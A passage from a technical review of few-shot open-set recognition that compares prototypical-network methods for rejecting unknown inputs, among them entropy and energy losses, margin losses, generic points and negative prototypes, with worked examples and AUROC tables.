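Squared Euclidean distance treats every class as a ball of the same size. Liu and colleagues argue that this is fine for telling known classes apart but poor for rejection, because unknown embeddings can land anywhere and the best boundary around each class may have its own shape. They replace it with a Mahalanobis distance whose weights depend on the class:

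$$d(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{c}_k)=(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_k)^\top A_k(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_k),\qquad A_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}_i\in S_k} g(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the query's embedding and $A_k$ is a diagonal matrix with one weight per dimension. A second learned function $g$ predicts the weights from each support example, and the method averages them as it averages embeddings into a prototype. A large weight means the class is narrow in that dimension. Snell and colleagues found no benefit from class-specific variances, but they tested only accuracy on known classes.

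When the weights differ between classes, the large shared term no longer cancels in the softmax, but the probability score is still unreliable for rejecting unknown inputs. Suppose class A has weights (1, 1) and class B has weights (1, 0.5). The query (1, 50) is at distance 2501 from A and 1259 from B, so the network labels it B with near certainty, although it is closer to A in unweighted distance. Far from all the prototypes, the class with the smallest weights in the relevant direction gets the highest probability.

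Liu and colleagues tested each change separately on 5-way miniImageNet tasks with a ResNet-18. The margins of error are between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

| Training | 1-shot accuracy | 1-shot AUROC | 5-shot accuracy | 5-shot AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 56.31% | 58.94% | 74.19% | 66.00% |
| With the entropy loss | 56.34% | 60.94% | 74.14% | 67.92% |
| With the class-specific distance | 57.89% | 58.66% | 75.31% | 66.50% |
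| With both | 58.31% | 61.66% | 75.08% | 69.85% |

The distance alone makes almost no difference to rejection. The entropy loss alone adds about two points, and the two together add 2.7 points with one example per class and 3.9 with five. That makes some sense, because without pseudo-unknowns, training gives $g$ no information about how far a class extends on the sides that face no other known class.

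The pattern was stronger in 10-way 1-shot tasks, where AUROC rose from 71.32% to 74.97%. Oddly, both figures are far above the 5-way figures. Liu and colleagues conclude that more known classes make rejection easier.

Another experiment used PEELER to find the frames of a video that don't show its main object, given one to three frames that do. With only one class, the softmax probability is always 1, so only the distance can be used to reject a frame. Averaged over the dataset's ten object categories, PEELER misclassified 5.9 frames per category with the least labelling and 1.4 with the most. An earlier method misclassified 11.1 and 3.2, even though it also needed labelled examples of irrelevant frames.

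Jeong and colleagues retrained PEELER with a ResNet-12 and tested it on tieredImageNet, so their results allow a rough comparison between the benefit of the entropy loss and that of a better score. They class PEELER among the methods that reject by probability.

| Method on tieredImageNet | 1-shot AUROC | 5-shot AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, highest probability | 60.73% | 64.96% |
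| PEELER | 65.20% | 73.27% |
| Prototypical network, smallest distance | 72.40% | 79.22% |

PEELER's training gains 4.5 and 8.3 points over the plain network. Switching the plain network to the distance score gains much more, without retraining or pseudo-unknowns. Papers that propose a rejection loss should therefore compare it with the plain network using the distance score (bottom row), but few do. The idea behind the entropy loss is still in use. In the 2026 video tests by Berti and colleagues, a version that pushes all class probabilities towards equality mostly improved OSCR.

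### Energy losses

The energy score, $E=-\log\sum_k\exp(\text{logit}_k)$, keeps the absolute distance as long as the logits are negative distances. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Glocal Energy-based Learning for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, train on it directly. Their loss pushes the energy of known queries below one margin and the energy of pseudo-unknowns above another:

$$L_e=\begin{cases}\max(0,\;E-M_k)^2 & \text{for a known query}\\[2pt] \max(0,\;M_u-E)^2 & \text{for a pseudo-unknown}\end{cases}$$

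with $M_k=-1$ and $M_u=1$. (The formula in the main text has the sign of the second line reversed, which would reward pseudo-unknowns for coming closer. The pseudocode in the supplement has it right.)

If a pseudo-unknown is at distance 1 from each of five prototypes, every class gets a probability of 20%. The entropy loss is then already at its minimum and does not move the embedding. The energy is $1-\log 5=-0.61$, which is 1.61 below the margin, so the energy loss is $1.61^2=2.59$. If the embedding moves to distance 3 from every prototype, the probabilities stay at 20%, but the energy rises to 1.39 and the energy loss falls to zero. The energy loss therefore teaches the embedding to place unknown queries far from every prototype, which the entropy loss does not do.

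The margin for known queries is odd if only these distances count. A query exactly on its own prototype and very far from the other four has an energy of 0, so it can't reach −1 without also approaching other classes. The full model makes up the difference by adding a second energy, which comes from comparing parts of images and can be strongly negative. For each position in the query's feature map, the model finds the most similar positions in the class's average feature map, then adds up these similarities over the whole image. This "local" energy is meant for unknown images that resemble a known class overall but differ in some telling detail.

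Wang and colleagues tested the energy loss without the local part, which compares parts of images, on three datasets with one and five examples per class. The loss raised AUROC in all six tests, by 0.9 to 3.2 points, and lowered accuracy in five, by at most 1.1 points. On tieredImageNet, AUROC was 73.57% for 1-shot and 79.54% for 5-shot, barely above the plain network with the distance score. The full model reached 75.86% and 81.95%, so the local part contributes at least as much as the loss does. On CIFAR-FS, whose tiny photographs produce a feature map of only two by two positions, the local part made results slightly worse.

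Judged by FPR95, a more practical measure, the problem is still far from solved. In 5-shot tests on miniImageNet, FPR95 was 70.95% without the energy loss, 69.02% with it and 61.52% for the full model.

*Learning Relative Feature Displacement for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2023) also uses a margin-based rejection loss in its network, RFDNet, and reports 5-shot AUROC gains of 1.7 to 5.2 points over earlier methods on the same three datasets. When Wang and colleagues used RFDNet's ResNet-18 encoder in their own model, the two models scored within one point of each other in all six tests, and each scored higher in some. The published advantage of one such loss over another often depends on the encoder.

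### A margin around each known class

Pseudo-unknowns aren't strictly necessary. If training packs each known class into a small ball and keeps the other known classes well outside it, an unknown query has more empty space to fall into. Che, An and Xue (2023), in *Boosting Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition with Multi-Relation Margin Loss*, give each class $c$ a radius $R_c$ around its prototype and average the following loss over the classes of an episode:

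$$\lambda R_c^2+\frac1\alpha\log\Big[1+\sum_{+}e^{\alpha(d-R_c)}\Big]+\frac1\beta\log\Big[1+\sum_{-}e^{-\beta(d-R_c-m)}\Big]$$

In each sum, $d$ is the distance from the prototype to a support example. The first sum runs over the class's own examples and grows when they lie outside the radius. The second runs over examples from other classes and grows when they come within a margin $m$ of the ball. The settings are $\lambda=0.1$, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=3$ and $m=1$.

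Suppose the radius is 2, and an example of the class and an example of another class are both at distance 2.5. The three terms are 0.40, 0.97 and 0.57, which total 1.94. If training moves the class's own example to distance 1 and the other to distance 4, the terms become 0.40, 0.31 and 0.02, and the total falls to 0.73. Once per epoch, the method resets each radius so that about 90% of the other classes' examples lie beyond the ball and its margin.

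Almost all of the improvement reported for this loss on tieredImageNet comes from scoring inputs by distance instead of probability. A prototypical network fine-tuned with the loss reached an AUROC of 72.99% in 1-shot tests and 78.18% in 5-shot tests, compared with 60.73% and 64.96% for the plain network. Che and colleagues scored their own network by distance, while the figures they cite for the plain one use probability. When both networks are scored by distance, the loss raises AUROC by 0.6 points in 1-shot tests and lowers it by 1.0 point in 5-shot tests.

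One-shot training also limits the loss to pushing classes apart. Each class has only one support example, and its prototype is that example, so there is no spread to reduce.

The loss works better on top of FEAT, a method that adjusts the prototypes to each task with an attention layer. With distance as the score in both cases, adding the loss raised FEAT's AUROC on tieredImageNet from 69.36% to 74.30% for 1-shot and from 77.63% to 80.83% for 5-shot. With a stronger score that Jeong and colleagues designed for such adjusted prototypes, the loss still added between 1.0 and 3.0 points in all six tests on three datasets, which is a real benefit but far smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

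### The scatter loss

Bjerge, Bodesheim and Karstoft (2024), in *Few-Shot Learning with Novelty Detection*, also train without leaving any class out. Their loss treats each query's distances to the wrong prototypes in its episode as a substitute for the distances of unknown queries. From all correctly classified queries, they collect the distances to the right prototype, with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the distances to the wrong ones, with mean $\mu_o$ and standard deviation $\sigma_o$. The scatter loss is

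$$J_s=\frac{\sigma_k+\sigma_o}{|\mu_k-\mu_o|}$$

If the distances to the right prototype are 1 and 3 and the distances to the wrong ones are 5 and 9, the means are 2 and 7 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The loss is then (1 + 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.6. If the first pair were 1.5 and 2.5 instead, the loss would fall to 0.5.

The loss pools distances from different queries, so it can use information that the softmax discards. A known query at (1, 50) has practically no effect on the ordinary loss. In this loss, its distances of about 50 to both prototypes would greatly increase both standard deviations, so training would tend to move the query closer to the prototypes.

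The total loss is $\alpha J_s$ plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the ordinary loss. Bjerge and colleagues tested on known classes plus one unknown class, using a threshold they had chosen on separate validation classes. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the unknown class. In 5-shot tests on Omniglot, replacing the ordinary loss entirely with the scatter loss ($\alpha = 1$) raised F1 from 0.880 to 0.916 with 5 known classes and from 0.637 to 0.828 with 30. Accuracy on the known classes also rose slightly, from 95.0% to 96.2% with 30 known classes.

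The scatter loss worked less well on the photographs in miniImageNet, where large values of $\alpha$ made results worse and the best model used 0.1. That model's F1 was 0.611 with 5 known classes and 0.102 with 19. Bjerge and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the images. A more specific reason may be that the loss ignores misclassified queries, so a network that still makes many mistakes learns nothing from them. The results on bird photographs fit this explanation. The encoder in that experiment started from weights trained on ImageNet and made few mistakes, and the best results again came from the scatter loss alone.

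Even on Omniglot, one example per class was too few to reject unknown characters reliably. With 30 known classes, the system rejected 95% of the unknown characters, but only 21% of the characters it rejected were unknown.

### Pulling embeddings onto fixed prototypes

A 2025 system takes the simplest approach of all. Shi, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoConNet*, compute the prototypes first and then train an extra module $R$ to map each known image's embedding onto its prototype $\mathbf{c}_k$, with the loss

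$$\mathcal{L}_{align}=\|R(f(\mathbf{x}))-\mathbf{c}_k\|^2$$

up to a constant. They hope that $R$ will fail to do the same for images of unknown classes. If a query's output is not similar enough to the prototype of its predicted class, the system rejects it and passes it to CLIP, which then picks a label by comparing the image with class names.

The test set had 374 classes with four training images each, plus 29 kinds of car that were not in training. With the BEiT image encoder, accuracy rose from 51.44% for the plain classifier to 81.43% for the full system. We can learn little about rejection from this gain, because the plain classifier has no label for the cars and gets them all wrong, while the full system can use CLIP, which scores 70.94% on the same test by itself. The other parts of the system also help, since accuracy rose from 76.72% to 83.62% on a test set with no unknown classes.

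### Does it matter which pseudo-unknowns are used?

The main objection to O-Proto, PEELER and the energy loss is that they teach the encoder to reject the pseudo-unknowns, which may not resemble the unknown inputs that appear later. Jeong and colleagues tested this by training with an entropy loss on pseudo-unknowns taken either from the training classes nearest to the episode's prototypes or from the farthest. They found that the choice greatly affected performance, and argue that this is especially serious in few-shot work, where the test classes are not known during training. The same objection applies to methods that learn a separate prototype for unknown inputs from pseudo-unknowns.

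Liu and colleagues report evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They varied the number of classes that supplied pseudo-unknowns in each episode but kept the total number of pseudo-unknown images fixed. This changed AUROC little compared with the gain from the loss itself. They suggest that with enough random episodes, the encoder ends up much the same regardless of how many such classes each episode contains.

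The two findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues changed how many classes appeared at a time but always drew them at random from the same 64, so over 30,000 episodes the encoder trained on all 64 in every version. Jeong and colleagues changed which classes the encoder trained on. That is the question that matters to someone choosing training data, and the evidence on it favours Jeong and colleagues. O-Proto's results also support them, with a gain of 22.5 points where the test unknowns matched the pseudo-unknowns and 2.8 where they did not.

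A test across datasets supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Jeong and colleagues took known classes from tieredImageNet and replaced the unknown ones with birds from CUB, which should be easier to reject. PEELER's 5-shot AUROC rose by only 2.8 points, to 76.10%. One version of their own method, which uses no pseudo-unknowns, rose by 8.1 points, to 90.12%. Part of that difference may come from how the two methods score queries.

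One response is to generate pseudo-unknown classes instead of picking them. *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies because the room in it grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The method estimates how each known class's embeddings spread out, combines these estimates to create pseudo-unknown classes, and trains the network to keep them nearer the centre than the known classes. The paper reports improvements in few-shot open-set recognition. The method still relies on real unknown classes roughly resembling mixtures of known ones.

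The encoder probably most needs training on the unknown inputs closest to the known classes. Outside the few-shot setting, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) found in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that many detectors accept such inputs with high confidence, and that a stronger encoder can make the problem worse. Pseudo-unknowns from a distant class, such as electric guitars in an episode about dogs, don't train the encoder to tell a Labrador from a Newfoundland.

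Choosing closer pseudo-unknowns is safe for image datasets, where the labels guarantee that the classes are different, but riskier for chatbots. For a teleconference bot, the most similar message from another bot may well be "please hang up now". The teleconference bot should accept this as a request to end the meeting, but a loss that treats it as unknown would train the bot to reject it.

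## Can unknown inputs be given a prototype of their own?

The energy loss and O-Proto's loss push pseudo-unknowns away from the known prototypes but don't push them toward any particular location. An alternative is to add a prototype for "none of these" and reject any query closer to it than to every class prototype. This prototype is difficult to place because there are no labelled examples of the unknown to average.

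### A cluster for unwanted images

Ren and colleagues added such a prototype in 2018 to help improve class prototypes with unlabelled images, not to reject queries. Suppose somebody has one labelled photograph of a unicycle and one of a scooter, and downloads more unlabelled photographs from the web. The method gives each downloaded image a weight for each class based on its distance from that class's prototype, then recomputes each prototype as a weighted average of labelled and unlabelled embeddings. Some of the downloads will show bicycles, which would distort the prototypes, so the method adds a "distractor" cluster at the origin of the embedding space to absorb them.

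An unlabelled image with embedding $\mathbf{z}$ gives cluster $c$, centred at $\mathbf{p}_c$, a share proportional to

$$\frac{1}{r_c}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_c\|^2}{r_c^2}\Big)$$

The length-scale $r_c$ is 1 for every class and is learned for the distractor cluster. Suppose the learned value is 5 and the only class has its prototype at (4, 0). For an image at (4, 1), 78% of the weight goes to the class. For an image at (4, 4), practically all of the weight goes to the distractor cluster, although the image is closer to the class prototype than to the distractor cluster's center at the origin. The large length-scale lets the distractor cluster account for images far from every class.

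In tests where half the unlabelled images came from distractor classes, the extra cluster improved accuracy with one labelled example per class but reduced it with five. On tieredImageNet, 1-shot accuracy rose from 49.88% to 51.36%, while 5-shot accuracy fell from 68.32% to 67.56%. Ren and colleagues thought a single cluster was "likely too simplistic", because the distractors came from several unrelated classes. Their alternative replaces the distractor prototype with a learned cut-off distance around each class and largely ignores unlabelled images beyond it. This gave 51.38% accuracy in the 1-shot test and 69.08% in the 5-shot test.

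### A fixed point for everything unknown

Kvinge and colleagues use an extra point to reject queries. They call it the generic representation because it stands for the data as a whole rather than any particular class. The point stays at the origin throughout training, and a linear layer with a bias after the encoder lets the network arrange the embeddings around it. In principle, the origin works as well as any other point, because the bias can shift all the embeddings.

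Write $\mathbf{z}$ for the query's embedding after this layer, $\mathbf{g}$ for the generic point and $\mathbf{c}_k$ for the prototypes. The softmax gets one more output, which serves as the rejection score:

$$s(\mathbf{z})=\frac{\exp(-\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{g}\|)}{\exp(-\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{g}\|)+\sum_k\exp(-\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_k\|)}$$

The distances are not squared. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the query, and otherwise it picks the nearest class. (One sentence of the paper has this the wrong way round and accepts queries with a high score. The paper's algorithm has it right.)

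In one example, two classes have prototypes at (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and the generic point is at (0, 0). The generic point's score is 0.12 for a query at (3, 0) and 0.86 for a query at (0, 2), between the classes. But its score is only 0.02 for a query at (50, 0), so the system accepts that query more readily than the one at (3, 0). The generic point's output is part of the same softmax as the class outputs, so a distance common to all of them still cancels. The generic point therefore catches queries that fall among the classes but not those far beyond them.

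A variant that Kvinge and colleagues call background detection doesn't have this weakness. It replaces the distance to the generic point with a constant $M$, so a query far from every prototype always gets a score near 1. The value of $M$ affects training, but it doesn't change the order of the scores once the network is trained. The score depends on the query only through $\sum_k\exp(-\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_k\|)$, so it is another form of the energy score, computed from unsquared distances.

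A third version, the centred one, is for data unlike the training data. An encoder that has never trained on fruit or aircraft won't necessarily arrange their embeddings around the origin, so this version puts the generic point at the average of all the support and query embeddings in the task. It requires a batch of queries, so a chatbot could not use it on its first message. The point would also move with the mix of messages in the batch.

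*Model-Agnostic Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues, 2022) also relies on a batch of queries. Its method, OSTIM, adds an outlier prototype at test time and adjusts the assignments to maximise their mutual information with the embeddings, which favours confident assignments that don't all go to the same class. OSTIM needs no special training of the encoder, and on five datasets it detected unknown queries better than earlier methods, including others that used the whole batch.

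### Where a query has to land

The generic point makes the encoder's task harder. Suppose an image belongs to class $k$ and the system picks whichever is nearest to its embedding $\mathbf{z}$, a prototype or the generic point. If class $k$ is in the support set, $\mathbf{z}$ must be nearer to $\mathbf{c}_k$ than to $\mathbf{g}$. If the next support set leaves class $k$ out, the same image becomes unknown, and $\mathbf{z}$ must be nearer to $\mathbf{g}$ than to any other class's prototype. The encoder doesn't know which classes are in the support set, so $\mathbf{z}$ is the same both times and has to meet both conditions:

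$$\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_k\|<\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{g}\|<\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_j\|\quad\text{for every other class } j$$

An input from a known class must be nearest to its own class's prototype and second nearest to the generic point. An ordinary prototypical network requires only the first condition.

Kvinge and colleagues prove three propositions about this condition, treating the prototypes as fixed. They first show that the boundaries halfway between each pair of points divide the space into cells, and that every location in a cell has the same order of distances to those points. A cell is valid for class $k$ only if the order starts with $\mathbf{c}_k$ and then $\mathbf{g}$. Cells whose order starts with two class prototypes are not valid for any class.

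According to the next proposition, a class may have no valid location at all, which can't happen in an ordinary prototypical network with distinct prototypes. Put class A at (0, 0), class B at (−1, 0) and the generic point G at (1, 0). Only the first coordinate matters:

```
Points                  B               A               G
Coordinate             -1               0      0.5      1
Nearer to B than G  ====================
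Nearer to G than A                               ============
```

An image of class B has to lie in both shaded ranges, which don't overlap because A is between B and the generic point G. When B is missing from the support set, an image on B's prototype is nearer to A than to G, so the system labels it A. Other arrangements give every class a valid region. With the generic point at the origin and four prototypes at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the region for the class at (1, 0) is a strip where the first coordinate is above 0.5 and the second is between −0.5 and 0.5.

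The last proposition is that the valid region of each class, if it has one, touches the central region where the generic point is nearest. Consider a straight line from a valid location for class $k$ to the generic point $\mathbf{g}$. Both ends of the line are nearer to $\mathbf{g}$ than to any other class's prototype, and so is every point between them, because each boundary is flat. The line therefore crosses only one boundary between first and second place, the one between $\mathbf{c}_k$ and $\mathbf{g}$, which leads directly into the central region. The classes are thus arranged radially around the generic point. A plot of a trained network's embeddings shows this pattern, whereas background detection only produces tighter clusters.

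The double inequality also shows what the method demands of similar classes. For an image exactly on its own prototype, it requires the prototype to be nearer to the generic point than to any other prototype. Newfoundlands and Labradors would have to be farther apart than either is from the centre of the whole space, and so would every other pair of breeds. (The condition is strict only when the system picks the nearest point. Another threshold moves the boundaries.)

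### How the fixed point did in tests

Kvinge and colleagues compared their three versions with two methods that Wang, Vicol and colleagues had proposed in 2019, the minimum-distance score and the learnable class boundary (LCBO). LCBO feeds a query's embedding and a class's prototype into a small fully connected network, which outputs a score for the pair. The system rejects the query if its highest score across all classes is below a threshold. LCBO resembles a relation network and allows non-spherical class boundaries.

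The figures are AUROC scores from 5-way 5-shot tests with a ResNet-18, in which half the queries were unknown. The network was trained on other classes of the same dataset for the top three rows and on ImageNet for the rest.

| Test images | Smallest distance | LCBO | Constant distance | Generic point | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 84.7% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| CUB | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 89.5% |
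| Omniglot | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 95.0% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Fruit, after ImageNet | 95.3% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 96.2% |
| Textures, after ImageNet | 72.7% | 65.3% | 71.8% | 75.2% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100, after ImageNet | 80.1% | 76.3% | 77.5% | 74.3% | 80.6% |
| Omniglot, after ImageNet | 85.5% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 82.1% |
| Aircraft, after ImageNet | 59.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 61.8% |

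On familiar kinds of images, the generic point does better than the smallest distance, by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 points on CUB. The constant-distance version does worse than the generic point on both datasets, even though it is the only one of the two that can reject distant queries. This suggests that most unknown queries in these datasets fall among the known classes and few lie far from them.

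The generic point loses its advantage on unfamiliar images, where it does worse than the smallest distance on four of the five datasets. Centring it puts it slightly ahead again on fruit and CIFAR-100, and far ahead on textures. On aircraft, the centred version's 61.8% is the best result but still close to chance. Its margin of error is 4.7 points, so its lead over the smallest distance is doubtful, and with a larger encoder, ResNet-50, that lead was only 0.6 points. If the encoder gives different airliners nearly the same embedding, no choice of generic point can separate them.

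The ranking changes with a small encoder. With the four-block network from 2017, LCBO was the best method on all three datasets when trained and tested on the same dataset. It reached 75.89% on CIFAR-100, compared with 67.18% for the smallest distance, and 71.96% on CUB, where the smallest distance and the generic point both reached about 66.6%. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that a learned boundary works better when the embedding has fewer dimensions or carries less information. They also wonder whether LCBO would need a larger scoring network to work well with a larger encoder. LCBO transfers badly to other datasets. After training on ImageNet, it was 17 points behind the smallest distance on Omniglot, presumably because the boundaries it had learned for photographs didn't suit handwriting.

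### A negative prototype for each task

A fixed point is the same for every support set, but the best threshold for rejecting inputs may differ between tasks. A distance that suggests an unknown input in a task with five dog breeds could be normal in a task with a dog, a guitar and three vehicles. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, simulated 45,000 tasks and found that the best thresholds for a classifier trained with PEELER's loss were spread widely between 0 and 1.

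Their remedy is to compute a "negative prototype" $\mathbf{p}^-$ from the class prototypes of the task. The system rejects a query if its cosine similarity to $\mathbf{p}^-$ is higher than its similarity to any class prototype. The similarity to $\mathbf{p}^-$ is thus a threshold that varies with the task and the query. If two queries both have a similarity of 0.6 to their nearest class prototype, the system accepts the one whose similarity to $\mathbf{p}^-$ is 0.5 and rejects the one whose similarity to $\mathbf{p}^-$ is 0.7.

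They tried several ways to compute the negative prototype:

- The simplest is the plain average of the class prototypes.
- A small network can transform that average.
- An attention layer can first mix the class prototypes with each other, or with the weight vectors of the training classes, before the averaging.
- The attention layer can also use word embeddings of the class names.

Each training step uses a pair of tasks, and the known queries of one serve as the pseudo-unknowns of the other. Every class in the pair is known in one task and unknown in the other, so the network can't learn that certain training classes are always unknown. Pairing the tasks raised 1-shot AUROC by 0.6 points on miniImageNet and 1.6 points on tieredImageNet, compared with using separate tasks.

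Huang and colleagues measured the accept-or-reject decision as well as the ranking, using F1 averaged over the five known classes and the unknown class. In 1-shot tests on miniImageNet, the classifier with a fixed threshold scored between 31 and 45, and a threshold of 0.5 worked best. Using the plain average of the class prototypes as a negative prototype scored 45.6 and needed no chosen threshold. Attention to the training classes raised this to 47.0, and class names to 48.0. Most of the practical benefit therefore comes from having a negative prototype, and the more elaborate ways of computing it add a point or two.

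The gain in AUROC is small when the plain network also rejects by distance. On tieredImageNet, the version with attention to the training classes reached 73.43% in 1-shot and 81.64% in 5-shot tests, against 72.40% and 79.22% for the plain network. The version that attends only to the task's own classes reached 72.74% and 78.66%, which is no better overall than the plain network.

### Dummy prototypes for spoken keywords

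A voice assistant that learns new commands from a few recordings has the same problem as the teleconference bot. In *Dummy Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Open-Set Keyword Spotting*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2022) built a test from one-second recordings of single words. The network trains on 15 words, such as "happy" and "tree", and the test uses ten others, such as "yes", "left" and "stop". Each test task has five known words, and its unknown class can also include silence.

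A small network computes the "dummy" prototype. It processes each class prototype separately, takes the maximum of each output across the classes, and maps the result back into the embedding space. Because it takes a maximum, the order of the classes doesn't matter. In training, the dummy is a sixth class, and pseudo-unknowns are labeled as belonging to it.

The softmax divides the squared distance to the dummy by three times as much as the squared distances to the classes. Kim and colleagues explain this only as a way to make the dummy's loss easier to reduce, but it also changes the shape of the accepted region. Put a class at (0, 0) and the dummy at (4, 0). A query at (−50, 0) has squared distances of 2500 to the class and 2916 to the dummy, so with equal divisors it is assigned to the class. If the dummy's squared distance counts for a third, it becomes 972, and the query is assigned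 to the dummy. The accepted region is now the inside of a circle of radius 3.46 centred at (−2, 0), rather than everything to the left of a straight line. The learned length-scale of Ren and colleagues' distractor cluster has the same effect. In 5-shot tests with a ResNet-12, using the larger divisor for the dummy raised AUROC from 82.2% to 86.7%.

The full method scored 78.8% with one recording per word and 86.7% with five. The plain prototypical network scored 60.7% and 68.4%, but the fairer comparison is with a method by Jeong and colleagues that rejects by distance, which scored 73.2% and 83.3%. The full method was also slightly more accurate than the plain network on known words. With a small four-block encoder, the distance-based method fell to 51.1% and 53.1%, barely above chance, while the dummy method scored 65.9% and 73.9%.

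The dummy method's lead nearly disappears on photographs. On miniImageNet, it scored 70.2% and 77.8%, while the best versions of Jeong and colleagues' method scored 70.2% and 77.4%.

### Negatives from the background of an image

Song, Zhang and Lin (2022), in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns*, take negative examples from the backgrounds of the support images. A photograph of a bird, for example, also shows branches and sky, which belong to none of the known classes. Their method adds a few extra class vectors with random starting values, then fine-tunes these and the known prototypes on each task. Image features keep their class label, and background features get the label of the nearest extra vector.

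To find the background, the method multiplies the features at each position of the image by the weight vector of the image's class. This gives a map in which high values mark positions that look like the class. A single map tends to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so the method suppresses that part, computes the map again on what is left, and adds up the maps from several rounds. Four rounds worked best in 1-shot tests. The method treats the positions that the combined map doesn't cover as background.

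On tieredImageNet, the pretrained network had a 5-shot AUROC of 78.54%, and the complete method raised it to 82.76%. More than half of that gain, 2.4 points, came from ordinary episodic training with cosine similarity. Background features from a single map added 1.5 points, and the remaining refinements added 0.35.

The largest improvement was on birds. Song and colleagues report that AUROC on CUB rose from 68.43% to 75.88% in 1-shot tests and from 75.09% to 83.70% in 5-shot tests, compared with their own baseline. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning makes the known prototypes less sensitive to background such as a branch, so the branch no longer raises an unknown bird's similarity to them. This would fit the rise of about five points in accuracy on the known species in both tests. The extra vectors are less likely to help by resembling the unknown classes, since an unknown bird looks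 far more like a known bird than like a branch.

### Negatives from the training classes

A negative prototype computed from the known classes may resemble them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Unknowns from Unknowns*, argue that a negative prototype made from Dalmatians will resemble some other dog, and so won't represent a guitar. Their plots of Huang and colleagues' method show some negative prototypes overlapping the known ones, where they would cause the system to reject queries that belong to known classes.

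They start from the training classes instead, where examples are plentiful. For each training class $j$, they learn an "open weight" $\mathbf{o}_j$, a vector that should be far from the images of class $j$ and close to all the others. To get this, they reverse the sign in the usual softmax, so that a class becomes more probable as the distance to its vector grows:

$$p(y=j\mid\mathbf{x})=\frac{\exp(d(f(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{o}_j))}{\sum_i\exp(d(f(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{o}_i))}$$

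An attention layer compares each class in a new task with the training classes and mixes their open weights in proportion to how closely they resemble it. If Dalmatians resemble hounds and terriers, the negative for Dalmatians is a blend of "not a hound" and "not a terrier". The method averages these blends over the task's classes and passes the result through several small networks, each outputting one negative prototype.

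Zhang and colleagues found that adding these negatives raised AUROC on miniImageNet from 71.94% to 73.54% in 1-shot tests and from 77.99% to 82.44% in 5-shot tests. They also trained on pairs of tasks, as Huang and colleagues do, but in their tests this helped only when they added a loss that pulls the negatives of each task towards the class prototypes of the other. With that loss, AUROC reached 74.18% in 1-shot tests and 83.63% in 5-shot tests.

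The table compares AUROC for the main methods, all with a ResNet-12. The last row is the energy model from 2023, which has no prototype for unknown inputs.

| Method | miniImageNet 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-shot | tieredImageNet 1-shot | tieredImageNet 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, smallest distance | – | – | 72.40% | 79.22% |
| Dummy prototypes (Kim and colleagues) | 70.2% | 77.8% | – | – |
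| Attention to training classes (Huang and colleagues) | 72.41% | 79.85% | 73.43% | 81.64% |
| Image background (Song and colleagues) | 71.41% | 78.19% | 75.35% | 82.76% |
| Open weights (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.18% | 83.64% | 75.70% | 82.94% |
| Energy model | 73.70% | 82.29% | 75.86% | 81.95% |

The energy model slightly outperforms Zhang and colleagues' method in 1-shot tests on tieredImageNet, although they write that their method beats all others in every setting. The open weights lead the energy model by 0.5 to 1.4 points in the rest of the table. Negative prototypes improve on the plain network with a distance score by up to 3.7 points, but a method without negative prototypes also improves on it.

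### One negative prototype or several?

Unknown inputs have nothing in common except that their class is missing from the support set, so a Labrador, a guitar and a fire engine won't form one cluster. Ren and colleagues raised this objection to their own distractor cluster. The usual response is to use several negative prototypes and reject a query if its nearest prototype is one of them.

Using more than one prototype for unknown inputs helps only a little. Huang and colleagues gained about one point of F1 by going from one prototype to five, or two points in the version with class names. In Kim and colleagues' tests, going from one dummy prototype to three raised AUROC by 0.1 points with one recording per word and by 0.8 with five, and adding more made no further difference. Song and colleagues got their best 5-shot result on miniImageNet with two extra vectors.

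One reason is that the negatives tend to collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained up to eight at once and found that, without their extra loss, no more than three were ever the nearest negative to a test image. Adding the loss brought all of them into use, and results improved as the number of negatives rose to five. Forcing the network to use all the negatives equally lowered 1-shot AUROC from 74.18% to 72.40%. Equal use is too strict because if a task's unknown images are all dogs, one negative should be free to handle them all.

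The other reason is that a negative prototype only has to be closer to the unknown queries than the known prototypes are, not close in absolute terms. For example, suppose four classes have prototypes at (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 0) and (0, −4), and the negative prototype is at the origin. Unknown queries at (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) are farther from each other than either is from the nearest class, so they hardly form a cluster, yet the negative prototype is the nearest one to both. A query at (50, 50) would be closer to a known prototype, but giving the negative prototype a larger length-scale fixes that without adding a second one.

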